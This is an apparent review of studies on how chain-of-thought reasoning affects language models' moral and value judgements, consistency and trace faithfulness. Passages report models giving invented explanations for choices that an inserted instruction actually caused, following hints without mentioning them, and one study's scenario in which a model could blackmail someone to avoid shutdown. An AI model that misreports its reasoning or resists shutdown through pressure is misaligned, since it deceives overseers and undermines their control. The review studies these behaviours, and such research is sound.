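A trace's closing sentence names the chosen option but rarely ranks the others, and the researchers conclude that models rely on their own tendencies to rank those. If this result held for the festival item, a trace ending in "so I choose 2" would lead most models to 2, but whether 1 or 3 came second would depend on the model.

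The distance figure is less reliable than the other two because of how the researchers calculated it. A model gives each option a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. The researchers instead divided each raw score by the total. With invented scores of 20, 18 and 17, their method gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, while the model's actual probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same amount to every raw score would change the researchers' numbers but not the model's probabilities. Some of the 83.3% may therefore reflect how large each model's raw scores tend to be. Accuracy and ranking depend only on the order of the options, so the problem doesn't affect them.

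The experiment was about human label variation, or how people label the same text differently. Its items test what a text implies, and none is a value survey item. A reasoning trace about a value item may also end with "it depends on the town", which would probably influence another model's answer less than a definite verdict would.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used a format closer to that of a value item. They asked 17 models to rate how plausible an answer to a commonsense question was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Adding a short argument for the answer to the prompt raised the average rating by about 0.6, and adding an argument against it lowered the rating by between 0.8 and 1.25. When the prompt contained both arguments, the average moved by at most 0.22, but ratings of correct answers, which had started high, fell, and ratings of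 wrong answers, which had started low, rose.

GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, so most of the models were reading another model's text, and plausibility ratings are not value scores. Still, the result supports the festival example's main assumption that the considerations a model reads just before rating something raise or lower its rating.

### Reasons before and after a moral choice

A model may already favor an answer and write reasons to fit it, so a trace that discusses costs and ends in a 2 doesn't show that the costs led to the 2. To study this problem, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared reasons that models wrote before a choice with reasons they wrote after it.

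The researchers created 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. In one condition the model reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other it chose first and then explained. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) and eight deontological (about duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally). The researchers also sorted a sample by hand, and their labels agreed well with Gemini's.

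Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, and got 0.052 for reasons written before the choice and 0.230 for reasons written after it. About 53% of the reasons were therefore consequentialist before the choice and about 62% after it. They describe reasoning before the choice as leaning towards deontology, but on average it was split almost evenly.

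Explanations written after the choice therefore emphasise different things from reasoning written before it. This may be partly because the models were explaining different choices, since they saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first. Their reasons alone would suggest the opposite, because they cited outcomes less often in that condition. One explanation is that the two kinds of reason can support the same choice, and models that often wrote about the equal value of every life also tended to save the larger group.

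The researchers then looked at whether the reasons a model gave were related to its choices. Across models, how often a model saved the larger group correlated much more strongly with the types of reason it gave before choosing than with the types it gave in later explanations. They conclude that reasoning written before the choice is the better guide to a model's decisions, but note that they cannot establish causality. An existing tendency to favor larger groups could lead a model both to write about numbers and to save the larger group.

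Samway and colleagues paired six models that reason by default with similar models prompted to reason. In five of the six pairs, the model with built-in reasoning gave more consequentialist reasons. Findings about reasons in prompted chain-of-thought may therefore not apply to built-in reasoning.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' stated reasons fit their choices. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six moral dilemmas and classified the reasons by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0, no association, to 1, perfect association), but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to pair high-stage reasons with choices that fit lower stages.

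They also found that 86% of all responses belonged to the top two stages and that asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. If a model appeals to universal principles almost every time, the appeal can't explain why it chose different kinds of action in different dilemmas.

### Whether the trace produces the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful trace. The reasoning steps must make a causal difference, the conclusion must depend on them, and the trace must include everything critical to the answer. A trace that meets only the first two conditions shapes the answer without giving the full reason for it.

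The strongest evidence that models sometimes choose an answer before reasoning comes from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The researchers gave five small instruction-tuned models four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a social interaction is acceptable, which is closer to a value item than most tests of reasoning are. Before a model wrote any reasoning, they recorded its internal activations and used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict its final answer.

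On the social questions, the probe scored between 0.993 and 0.998 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the written reasoning with "..." changed at most 20% of any model's answers to these questions. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy for most models, the probe scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

A probe can predict an answer that the model has not committed to, because it may be detecting something in the question that would lead any line of reasoning to the same answer. Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed the models' activations in the direction the probe had found. This often reversed the answer, and the models then wrote reasoning to support the new one, in one case stating that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In a reasoning model that they tested separately, the same intervention reversed few answers. Most of the social questions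 may also be easier than a contested value item. What a model writes can more easily change its answer when it is close to undecided.

How often reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on the model's training. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions about common sense and graduate-level science, and on questions from law-school admission tests. Reasoning changed the answer in 65% of cases for models that learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Results from one kind of model may therefore not hold for another.

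The researchers also added false cues to the prompt, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X". In some of the imitation-trained models, the reasoning influenced the answer by moving step by step towards the suggestion, without mentioning the professor. In the reinforcement-trained models, the reasoning sometimes mentioned the cue even though the answer had been settled from the start.

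In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether text in a reasoning trace can control the answer to a subjective question by inserting text into the thinking section of three open reasoning models. They used 50 requests, such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", for which the models normally named an expected item (here Einstein) more than 99% of the time. The inserted text told the model to leave that item out and gave either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). The expected item then appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason.

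The researchers next asked the models why they had left the item out. The three models named the real cause in 1%, 5% and 18% of cases when the reason was absurd, and in 14%, 35% and 71% when it was plausible. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to include a range of fields. A model asked to justify its questionnaire answers afterwards may therefore invent a justification, even when its trace contains the actual cause.

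The inserted text, however, was an explicit instruction to omit something, which is a much stronger push than an ordinary consideration about costs or traditions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from another trace, into a model's reasoning about a fictional dilemma usually had little effect on the decision. They got larger and more reliable effects when they had the model rewrite the sentence until it had the meaning they wanted, then continue from there. Inserting outside text can therefore overstate or understate the effect of the model's own reasoning.

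Their method also shows that sentences that sound important can have little effect on what a model does. In a scenario where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether it did so. Sentences in which the model planned its next step had a larger effect.

Other influences can affect the answer through a trace without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and collected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of those traces. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This increase usually came from slight biases accumulating across sentences, rather than from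 any single sentence.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) found something similar in moral judgements. Nine models answered two-option moral questions with an added claim that experts or most people favoured one option. When the claim contradicted the benchmark's label, models abandoned answers that matched the label 37.1% of the time without reasoning and 50.7% with it. Much of that rise came from the smallest model, which went from 11.5% to 90.7%. Excluding that model, the average rose from 40.4% to 45.7%.

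The pressure had shaped the reasoning in 81.6% of the moral traces the researchers examined in which the model had given in. In another 16%, the reasoning reached the benchmark's answer but the model chose the other option. These categories rely on the benchmark's labels, which all nine models matched only about half the time before any pressure, no better than guessing. The evidence for the rise in changed answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for what went wrong inside the traces. That rise suggests that, on a questionnaire, reasoning can carry a slant in an item's wording into the score as easily as it can correct for one.

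Macar and colleagues also showed how to find which considerations change a particular answer. They asked a small reasoning model whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using résumés on which its answer varied between runs. For each résumé and candidate name, they generated 500 traces, restarted the model from every sentence and measured how each type of sentence changed the chance of a "yes". Sentences suggesting that the candidate was overqualified lowered it. Less predictably, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual also lowered it. A researcher could analyse the festival item in the same way to learn whether writing about costs lowers the rating. The method works only on items where the model's rating varies between runs.

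## Whether reasoning moves the average value profile

Reasoning can raise a model's answers to some items and lower its answers to others, so over a whole questionnaire the changes could add up to a different profile or largely cancel out. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies, which both found small changes in the average and larger changes in particular models or on particular items. Zhang and colleagues compared Schwartz profiles with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models' moral verdicts with thinking mode on and off.

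### Schwartz profiles from 106 models

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 closed models and 83 open ones on 242 World Values Survey items. They placed each item in 625 invented situations, which combined four circumstances (economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy) at five levels each, so each model answered about 150,000 questions.

Five language models decided which of Schwartz's ten values each item measures, and the study used the majority label. All five assigned an item on the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems a more natural fit. The models may agree because they share the same tendencies, so a "stimulation" score in this study may not measure quite what Schwartz's own questionnaire measures.

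The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1. On a four-option item, "very important" scores 1, the next two options score 0.66 and 0.33, and "not at all important" scores 0. A value's score is the average of its item scores.

To prompt reasoning, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, then subtracted the direct-answering score from the score after reasoning. They report separate results with and without reasoning for 56 models: 50 open models from the Qwen and Llama families and six accessed through providers' APIs. They tested only prompted reasoning and did not toggle a thinking mode. One of the six, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasons by default, so its "direct" answers may also have followed reasoning.

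### How large the shifts are

On average, reasoning raised hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, the two largest gains, and lowered power by 0.014. One step on a four-option item is about 0.33, so the rise in hedonism would result if one answer in six moved up by one option, and the drop in power if one answer in 24 moved down by one.

On average, switching models changes the value profile more than adding a reasoning prompt does. The paper gives each model's distance from the average human profile across all ten values. Tencent's Hunyuan 7B is 0.410 away and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 away, so the two must be at least 1.095 apart. Even GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, must be at least 0.186 apart. The average shift from reasoning, measured the same way, can be at most about 0.15, assuming that no value fell by more than achievement rose.

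A small average can hide large shifts in opposite directions. In a separate part of the paper, the researchers tried to steer two small models towards target values, and the reasoning condition changed the ten scores of Llama 3.2 3B by between 0.27 and 0.75. Those figures overstate the effect of neutral reasoning, because the method can include instructions such as reasoning "from a strictly utilitarian perspective". They also did not carry over to a safety dataset, where the model's shifts were between 0 and 0.25. The researchers had predicted that reasoning would be the cheapest effective way to change two of this model's values, universalism and security, but both predictions failed on the new data.

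### The claim about conservation and self-enhancement

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning biases models towards "conservation" and "self-enhancement". These are two of the four groups into which Schwartz sorts the ten values:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
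| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence |

Hedonism lies on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement.

The scores only partly support the claim of a shift towards self-enhancement. Achievement rose, but power, the other value that clearly belongs to self-enhancement, fell, and the average change for the two is less than +0.02. Adding hedonism raises the average to +0.03, but the rise in hedonism is equally good evidence of a shift towards openness to change. Achievement and power are neighbours on Schwartz's circle and should tend to move together, so their opposite changes are poor evidence of a shift towards self-enhancement.

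The paper's text gives no figures for the three conservation values, but each must have risen less than achievement. Elsewhere the paper describes the gains as a cluster of order, achievement and tradition, leaving out hedonism, which rose most, and power.

The scores are also uncentred, so a general tendency to pick more favourable options after reasoning would raise many values at once. If the average shift over all ten values were +0.03, centring would leave hedonism up by only 0.026 and power down by 0.044, making the fall in power the largest of the three changes. The safest summary is that reasoning slightly raised achievement and hedonism on this scale and left power about the same.

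### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. According to Zhang and colleagues, reasoning consistently shifts instruction-tuned models towards the average human profile, whereas base models shift in varying directions.

They measured this on a two-dimensional map of the profiles, drawn with UMAP. UMAP keeps similar profiles close together but distorts longer distances, so distances on the map cannot be compared with the 0-to-1 shifts above. For each model, they report the length and angle of the line from the centre of its answers to the centre of the human answers. The table summarises their figures for the 50 open models.

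| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 26 | 24 |
| Closer to the human centre after reasoning | 16 | 19 |
| Further from it after reasoning | 10 | 5 |
| Average angle, direct answering | 11.9° | 24.3° |
| Average angle, after reasoning | 10.3° | 8.3° |

Reasoning brought instruction-tuned models closer to the human centre more often than it did base models (79% against 62%), but with this few models the gap could easily be chance. The claim that instruction-tuned models' angles shift less than those of base models is wrong. The paper's example of a large shift is the 17.3° change in the angle of the base version of Qwen3-8B between direct answering and reasoning. By that measure, instruction-tuned models shifted by 17.6° on average and base models by 7.2°, and the five largest shifts were all in instruction-tuned models. In the tables, several instruction-tuned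 models had unusual angles when they answered directly, and reasoning reduced those angles.

Reasoning had opposite effects on two versions of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. It increased the base version's distance from the human centre from 2.4 to 6.7 units on the map, and reduced the tuned version's distance from 10.6 to 3.9. A model closer to this centre doesn't necessarily match the respondents of any particular country.

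The base models' direct answers also may not measure values at all. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that three base models each chose the first listed option on opinion questions at least 94.9% of the time, and they excluded these answers from their analysis for that reason. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes two of these models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B, but uses different items and prompts. If the same bias affected their results, a shift after "Let's think step by step" might only mean that the model had stopped picking the first option.

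### Sensitivity to the situation in the prompt

The 625 situations allowed Zhang and colleagues to test whether reasoning makes a profile depend less on context. For each value and each circumstance, they fitted a curve to the change in score as the pressure *p* rose from 0 to 1:

$$|v(p) - v_0| \approx |\chi|\,p - \gamma\,p^2$$

Here *v₀* is the score without any situation, *χ* measures how strongly the score responds to mild pressure, and *γ* measures how much the response levels off as the pressure grows. Each combination of the ten values and four circumstances has its own *χ*, making 40 in total. The researchers summarised them with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

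The norm fell 12%, from 1.58 with direct answering to 1.39 with reasoning. The paper's text calls this a fall of 8%, but the average ratio it reports between the two conditions, 0.88, fits 12%. Sensitivity to economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, while sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. If the paper calculated all these percentages in the same way, risk must have had little influence to begin with, or its rise would have offset more of the overall fall.

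This seems to conflict with Kim and Flanigan's finding that reasoning made models more likely to give in when a prompt said that experts or most people favoured one option. But a claim about what experts think points directly to an answer, and a model can build its reasoning around it. A description of someone's economic hardship doesn't name an option, so the model may give it less weight once it has written about the item itself.

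The paper also argues that reasoning has a systematic effect, because adding it to a regression improved or preserved the explained variance for all ten values, bringing the average to 0.60. This is weak evidence because, unless the researchers measured the fit on held-out data, an extra variable cannot reduce the explained variance, even if it is pure noise.

### Switching thinking mode on and off

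Madur tested five leading models from spring 2026 and changed only the provider's reasoning setting, so each model had the same weights in both conditions. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, questions on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and current dilemmas such as predictive policing. The models judged whether an action was permissible and chose one of six labels, such as utilitarian (a form of consequentialism) or deontological, for the ethical framework behind their verdict. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur used the majority answer.

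| Model | Change in setting | Average reasoning tokens per call | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off → budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Effort none → medium | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Level minimal → low | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off → on | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off → on | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

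Some of these changes would have occurred even if the setting had stayed the same. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its three framework labels disagreed on between 4 and 22. Taking the majority removes some of this noise, but two sets of three instant answers would still sometimes have different majorities. Estimating how many changes are due to thinking would require subtracting the rate at which this happens.

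Reasoning changed individual labels, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the overall shares. In DeepSeek-V3.1, 19% of the labels changed, while the utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48% and the deontological share from 46% to 47%. In GPT-5.5, the utilitarian share rose from 30% to 34% and the deontological share from 41% to 43%. The shares of the other three models barely changed. Madur found no statistically significant shift in any model.

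Some models also judged different people more consistently with thinking on. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, varying details such as nationality, age or income. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten with thinking off and on one with it on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. Most of these improvements amount to one scenario out of ten. Some inconsistency is also reasonable. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V3.1 allowed a parent to steal food for hungry children but not a middle-class professional who was simply not paying, and the two cases differ in need as well as social class.

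### Why the written reasons could not affect the verdict

In both modes, the prompt asked for a JSON object that gave the verdict first, then a confidence rating, a framework label, two or three sentences of reasoning and a statement of the principle. The written reasoning therefore justified a verdict the model had already given, so models whose thinking was fully off did answer directly in the instant condition. But the study can't show what happens when a model reasons in its visible reply before choosing.

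The framework labels are hard to interpret because the model writes them after its verdict. With thinking off, a label such as "utilitarian" may describe a rationale that fits the verdict rather than anything that led to it. With thinking on, the label also follows the trace. Madur checked the labels against the traces by counting typical words, such as "greatest good" for utilitarian reasoning and "dignity" for deontological reasoning. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the label matched the dominant vocabulary of the trace at least 90% of the time. For GPT-5.5 it matched 58% of the time, and for Claude 24%, but only 25 of Claude's 286 traces contained any of the words. Claude's figure therefore reflects its short, plainly worded traces more than the accuracy of its labels.

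### Disagreement between models

Over all 100 scenarios, the models' profiles were barely more alike with thinking on than with it off, so there was almost no sign that reasoning led all models towards similar conclusions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on.

Madur then split the scenarios into the 79 on which all five models had agreed with thinking off and the 21 on which at least one had dissented. The disputed scenarios included pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save five people, desecrating a flag and paying inheritance tax. On these 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten when thinking was on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

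The evidence for this narrowing is weak. A test on the paired counts gave a *p*-value of 0.026, but the paper makes about 20 comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would require a *p*-value below 0.0025. Three of the 21 scenarios are versions of the same case, and counting them as one raises the *p*-value to 0.038. Alpha on the disputed scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the change, −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero.

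Another problem is that scenarios counted as disputed if the models disagreed in one set of instant answers, and some of that disagreement was chance. A second set of instant answers would probably show more agreement on these scenarios, even without any reasoning. The models had all agreed on the other 79, so agreement there could only fall, and with thinking on, one model dissented on four of them. Across both groups, the average number of agreeing pairs rises only from about 9.0 to 9.1 out of 10. A fairer test would choose the disputed scenarios from one set of instant answers and compare the answers given with thinking to a second instant set.

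### Comparing thinking settings across providers

Models run with "thinking on" can do very different amounts of reasoning. Madur aimed for the lightest setting each provider offered, yet Qwen3.5 wrote about 80 times as many reasoning tokens per call as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude averaged 33 tokens, about one or two sentences, though it was allowed up to 1,024. A study that reports only the setting would make it look as if both models had the same treatment.

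The models' baseline reasoning levels also differed. GPT-5.5 went from no reasoning to medium effort, but Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that turns reasoning off, so its comparison is between minimal and low reasoning. That may be why its verdicts hardly changed even though it wrote far more reasoning tokens than GPT-5.5. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro could not be included because its lowest setting is "low". Sampling settings varied too, with Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature 0 and Claude and GPT-5.5 at their providers' defaults.

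For these reasons, the table of changed verdicts can't be used to rank the models by how much reasoning affects their values. Apart from Gemini, the share of changed verdicts rises with the number of reasoning tokens, which could mean that more reasoning changes more answers. But the models also differ in their training and instant answers, and five models are too few to separate these explanations. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning in steps within a single model and report the tokens it actually used. Reasoning settings also change over time. Anthropic, for example, has since recommended a different control from the fixed token budget in this study, so a later study may not reproduce a condition by copying its name.

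Comparisons within one model avoid most of these problems if the researcher describes the two conditions accurately. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the accurate description is that adding about 33 tokens of reasoning changed one verdict in 100. Adding a few thousand tokens could have a different effect.

### Choices between lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices with and without reasoning in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 life stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. The model, answering as an adult American, chose which of two lives it would prefer. In one condition it gave a single letter, and in the other it reasoned first at medium effort.

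The choices matched those of human respondents about equally well in both conditions, with correlations of 0.33 for direct answers and 0.36 after reasoning. The trade-offs behind the choices changed more. The researchers estimated how much income each life attribute was worth to the model and compared that with the estimate for people:

| Attribute | Direct answering | Reasoning before answering |
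|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 44% above the human estimate | 126% above |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 32% below the human estimate | 75% above |

With reasoning, the model valued longer life about 1.6 times as much, and avoiding hardship about 2.6 times as much, as it did when answering with a single letter. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 24 and 44 percentage points on the two longevity figures and 18 and 48 on the two hardship figures. Only the single-letter condition began the model's reply with a fixed phrase, so reasoning was not the only difference. Still, the result shows that a summary measure can stay almost the same while the weights behind it shift. The same could happen on a values questionnaire, and a researcher who checked only the overall match with another set of answers would miss it.

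Samway and colleagues found a clearer shift after reasoning, towards saving the larger group. That shift concerns a single trade-off, so it has less opportunity to cancel out than a change spread over ten values.

### Models trained to answer with or without reasoning

Liu and colleagues also compared direct answers with reasoning, but they trained separate models for the two conditions instead of switching reasoning on and off in one model. They took Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained base models on examples in which a chosen share of the answers, from 0% to 100%, came from one group. Most of the methods for training the reasoning versions used short reasoning texts that GPT-5.4 wrote to support the assigned answer.

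When most of the training answers came from one group, the models trained to answer directly sided with that group even more often than the training answers did. The versions that reasoned first stayed close to the proportions in their training data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats in about 70% of its answers after reasoning, and in more than 70% when answering directly.

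One possible explanation for the exaggeration in direct answers is that the researchers recorded only the most probable option. A model that answers directly and slightly favours one group on every question would be recorded as choosing that group every time. A model that reasons first may start out arguing for one group on some questions and for the other group on the rest, and its answers follow that reasoning. But the exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities, so the choice of readout can't explain all of it.

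The experiment shows that a model's average opinion can depend on whether it was trained to reason before answering. This result is not enough to predict what a thinking switch will do in a finished commercial model, because its training mixed answers with and without reasoning and its developers did not control the balance of opinions this way. The reasoning texts were also unusual, because GPT-5.4 wrote each one to justify an answer the researchers had already chosen.

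## Whether reasoning makes answers more stable

Reasoning can make a model's individual answers more or less stable even when its average value profile stays nearly the same. The effect a study finds depends partly on what the researcher changes between answers.

Repeat stability is how closely a model's answers agree when it gets the same prompt several times, so that any variation comes from sampling. Prompt stability is how closely they agree when the researcher changes the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rewording an item or reordering the options. Topic stability is whether a model takes the same side on different items about one topic. A model that always picks the first option listed has perfect repeat stability but poor prompt stability. Low topic stability isn't necessarily a fault, since someone can want to keep a town festival and still think old customs hold a society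 back.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) measured repeat stability on opinion items, along with a topic-consistency score that reasoning improved only slightly. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) shuffled a personality questionnaire while sampling the answers, which mixes repeat and prompt stability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested prompt stability by swapping the two options in investment choices.

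### The same prompt, five times

Kour and colleagues built the Preference, Opinion, and Belief survey (POBs), which has 401 items on 20 topics. Llama 3.3 70B drafted the items, and the researchers checked and edited them. Fourteen topics pair two opposing positions, such as free speech and social harmony. The other six include sports, careers and global conflicts. Every item has five graded options and a sixth, "Refused".

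Ten models, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, answered each item five times under each of three prompts. The direct prompt asked for only a letter, and the reasoning prompt asked for written reasoning followed by a letter. The self-reflection prompt showed the model its earlier response and asked it to reconsider. The researchers left temperature and other sampling settings at their defaults, as most users do.

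On topics with two sides, each answer has a polarity between −1 and 1. Reliability, the paper's name for repeat stability, compares every pair of answers to an item:

$$\bar{r}_q = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|p_i - p_j|}{2}$$

Here *k* is the number of valid answers and *pᵢ* is the polarity of the *i*th answer. One item asks whether there should be more government regulation of AI development, with "agree" coded as −0.5 and "neutral" as 0. If a model agrees four times and is neutral once, four of the ten possible pairs of answers differ by 0.5 and the other six don't differ. The halved differences sum to 1.0, so their mean over the ten pairs is 0.1 and the reliability is 1 − 0.1 = 0.90.

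A refusal is scored as the imaginary number 0.5*i*, which lies outside the scale from "disagree" to "agree". It is 0.5 from neutral and about 0.71 from both "agree" and "disagree". If the fifth answer had been a refusal, the reliability would have been 0.86.

A model that chose among the five graded options at random would average about 0.60, so the useful range of the scale is narrower than it looks. The models scored as follows.

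| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Large | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
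| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Reliability was lower with reasoning than with direct answering in nine of the ten models, by 0.01 to 0.04. A drop of 0.03 would result if one answer out of five moved by a single step on three more items in every ten. This is a small change, but the models' answers varied little to begin with, so the gap between two answers to the same item grew by almost 30% on average across the ten models. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the consistent drop across nine models is better evidence than any single difference.

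Kour and colleagues suggest two causes for the drop in reliability. Reasoning may bring out conflicting considerations that make the answer less stable, and the line of reasoning may vary from run to run. They found no consistent rise in refusals or unreadable replies that could explain the drop. But a fall in refusals can also lower reliability, because five refusals of the same item count as perfect agreement. The GPT models refused most often when answering directly and far less often after reasoning, so some of their drop may be due only to fewer refusals.

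The researchers' examples suggest that answers also change because a model can read "you" as either a person or the model itself. When asked how concerned it was about AI systems using its personal data, Llama 3.3 70B took a human point of view and answered "extremely concerned". On reflection, it noted that it has no personal data and switched to "not at all concerned". Its view of privacy may not have changed. Questionnaires written for people contain many such items, and a model that reasons has to choose an interpretation each time.

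The prompts also differ in more than whether they allow reasoning. Each includes two example replies that the researchers describe as coming from unrelated domains, but one is about whether to raise taxes on high incomes, and the survey covers socialism versus capitalism. In the reasoning prompt, that example weighs both sides and settles on a moderate increase, while in the direct prompt it gives only the answer's letter. This could affect what the models write and how much it varies.

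### The same questionnaire in 250 orders

For the reasoning comparison in their PERSIST test framework, Tosato and colleagues used 71 personality items, 44 from the Big Five Inventory (such as "Is talkative") and 27 from the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. The models rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers put the items in 250 random orders and asked them one at a time in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. They ran the Claude models only 70 times.

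The version that Tosato and colleagues published in 2026 covers five groups of models. The researchers switched reasoning on and off in two sets of Qwen3 models and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. They ran OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For DeepSeek, they appear to have compared two separate models, V3 and the reasoning-trained R1, so any difference between them may reflect training as well as reasoning.

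Item spread was higher with reasoning, or with more of it, in all five groups, and each increase was statistically significant. The researchers read the traces and found that a model would reason differently about the same item from run to run, and then reach different ratings.

They also measured how sure the models were of each answer, using perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}$$

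Here *p* is the probability the model gave its answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and 0.95 gives about 1.05. Perplexity fell with reasoning in GPT-OSS and both sets of Qwen3 models and did not change significantly for DeepSeek. Claude has no figure because Anthropic doesn't provide the probabilities. With reasoning, then, the models in most of the groups gave their ratings higher probabilities, but the ratings varied more between runs, as in the festival example.

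Average perplexity is a rough measure of certainty because one improbable answer can dominate it. A rating with probability 0.02 has a perplexity of 50, so it adds as much to the average as nearly 50 ratings with probability close to 1.

The size of the increase in spread is hard to judge because the paper shows the spreads only in a chart. Its text gives significance tests, but with hundreds of runs per item even a small increase can be significant. In the 2025 preprint, which did not include GPT-OSS or Claude and used different tests, the overall rise in spread on the original questionnaires was not significant (*p* = 0.109). Variability rose more in the smallest and largest models than in those in between. The rise was significant (*p* = 0.016) on items reworded to suit a language model, such as "I generate lengthy, detailed responses" in place of "Is talkative".

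Several features of the design limit what the increase can tell us about values:

- Spread over 250 orders combines the effect of order with sampling noise. At temperature 0, where there is almost no sampling noise, even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3, so order alone matters. The reasoning comparison used temperature 0.6 in both conditions, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. Repeating each of 25 orders ten times would have separated the two sources.
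- The same temperature is a different treatment in the two conditions. In direct answering, 0.6 sharpens the probabilities of the digits themselves, which in the invented festival example would cut the item spread from 0.84 to about 0.66. With reasoning, it sharpens the choice of every word in the trace, and the ratings at the end need not bunch together to the same degree.
- A chance difference early in the conversation could carry over into later items. In a separate test, keeping the conversation history made small models much more variable and large ones steadier.
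- A model may have no settled answer to "Is talkative" or "Worries a lot". Some Dark Triad items, such as "Most people can be manipulated", are closer to attitudes, but the reasoning results pool all 71 items.

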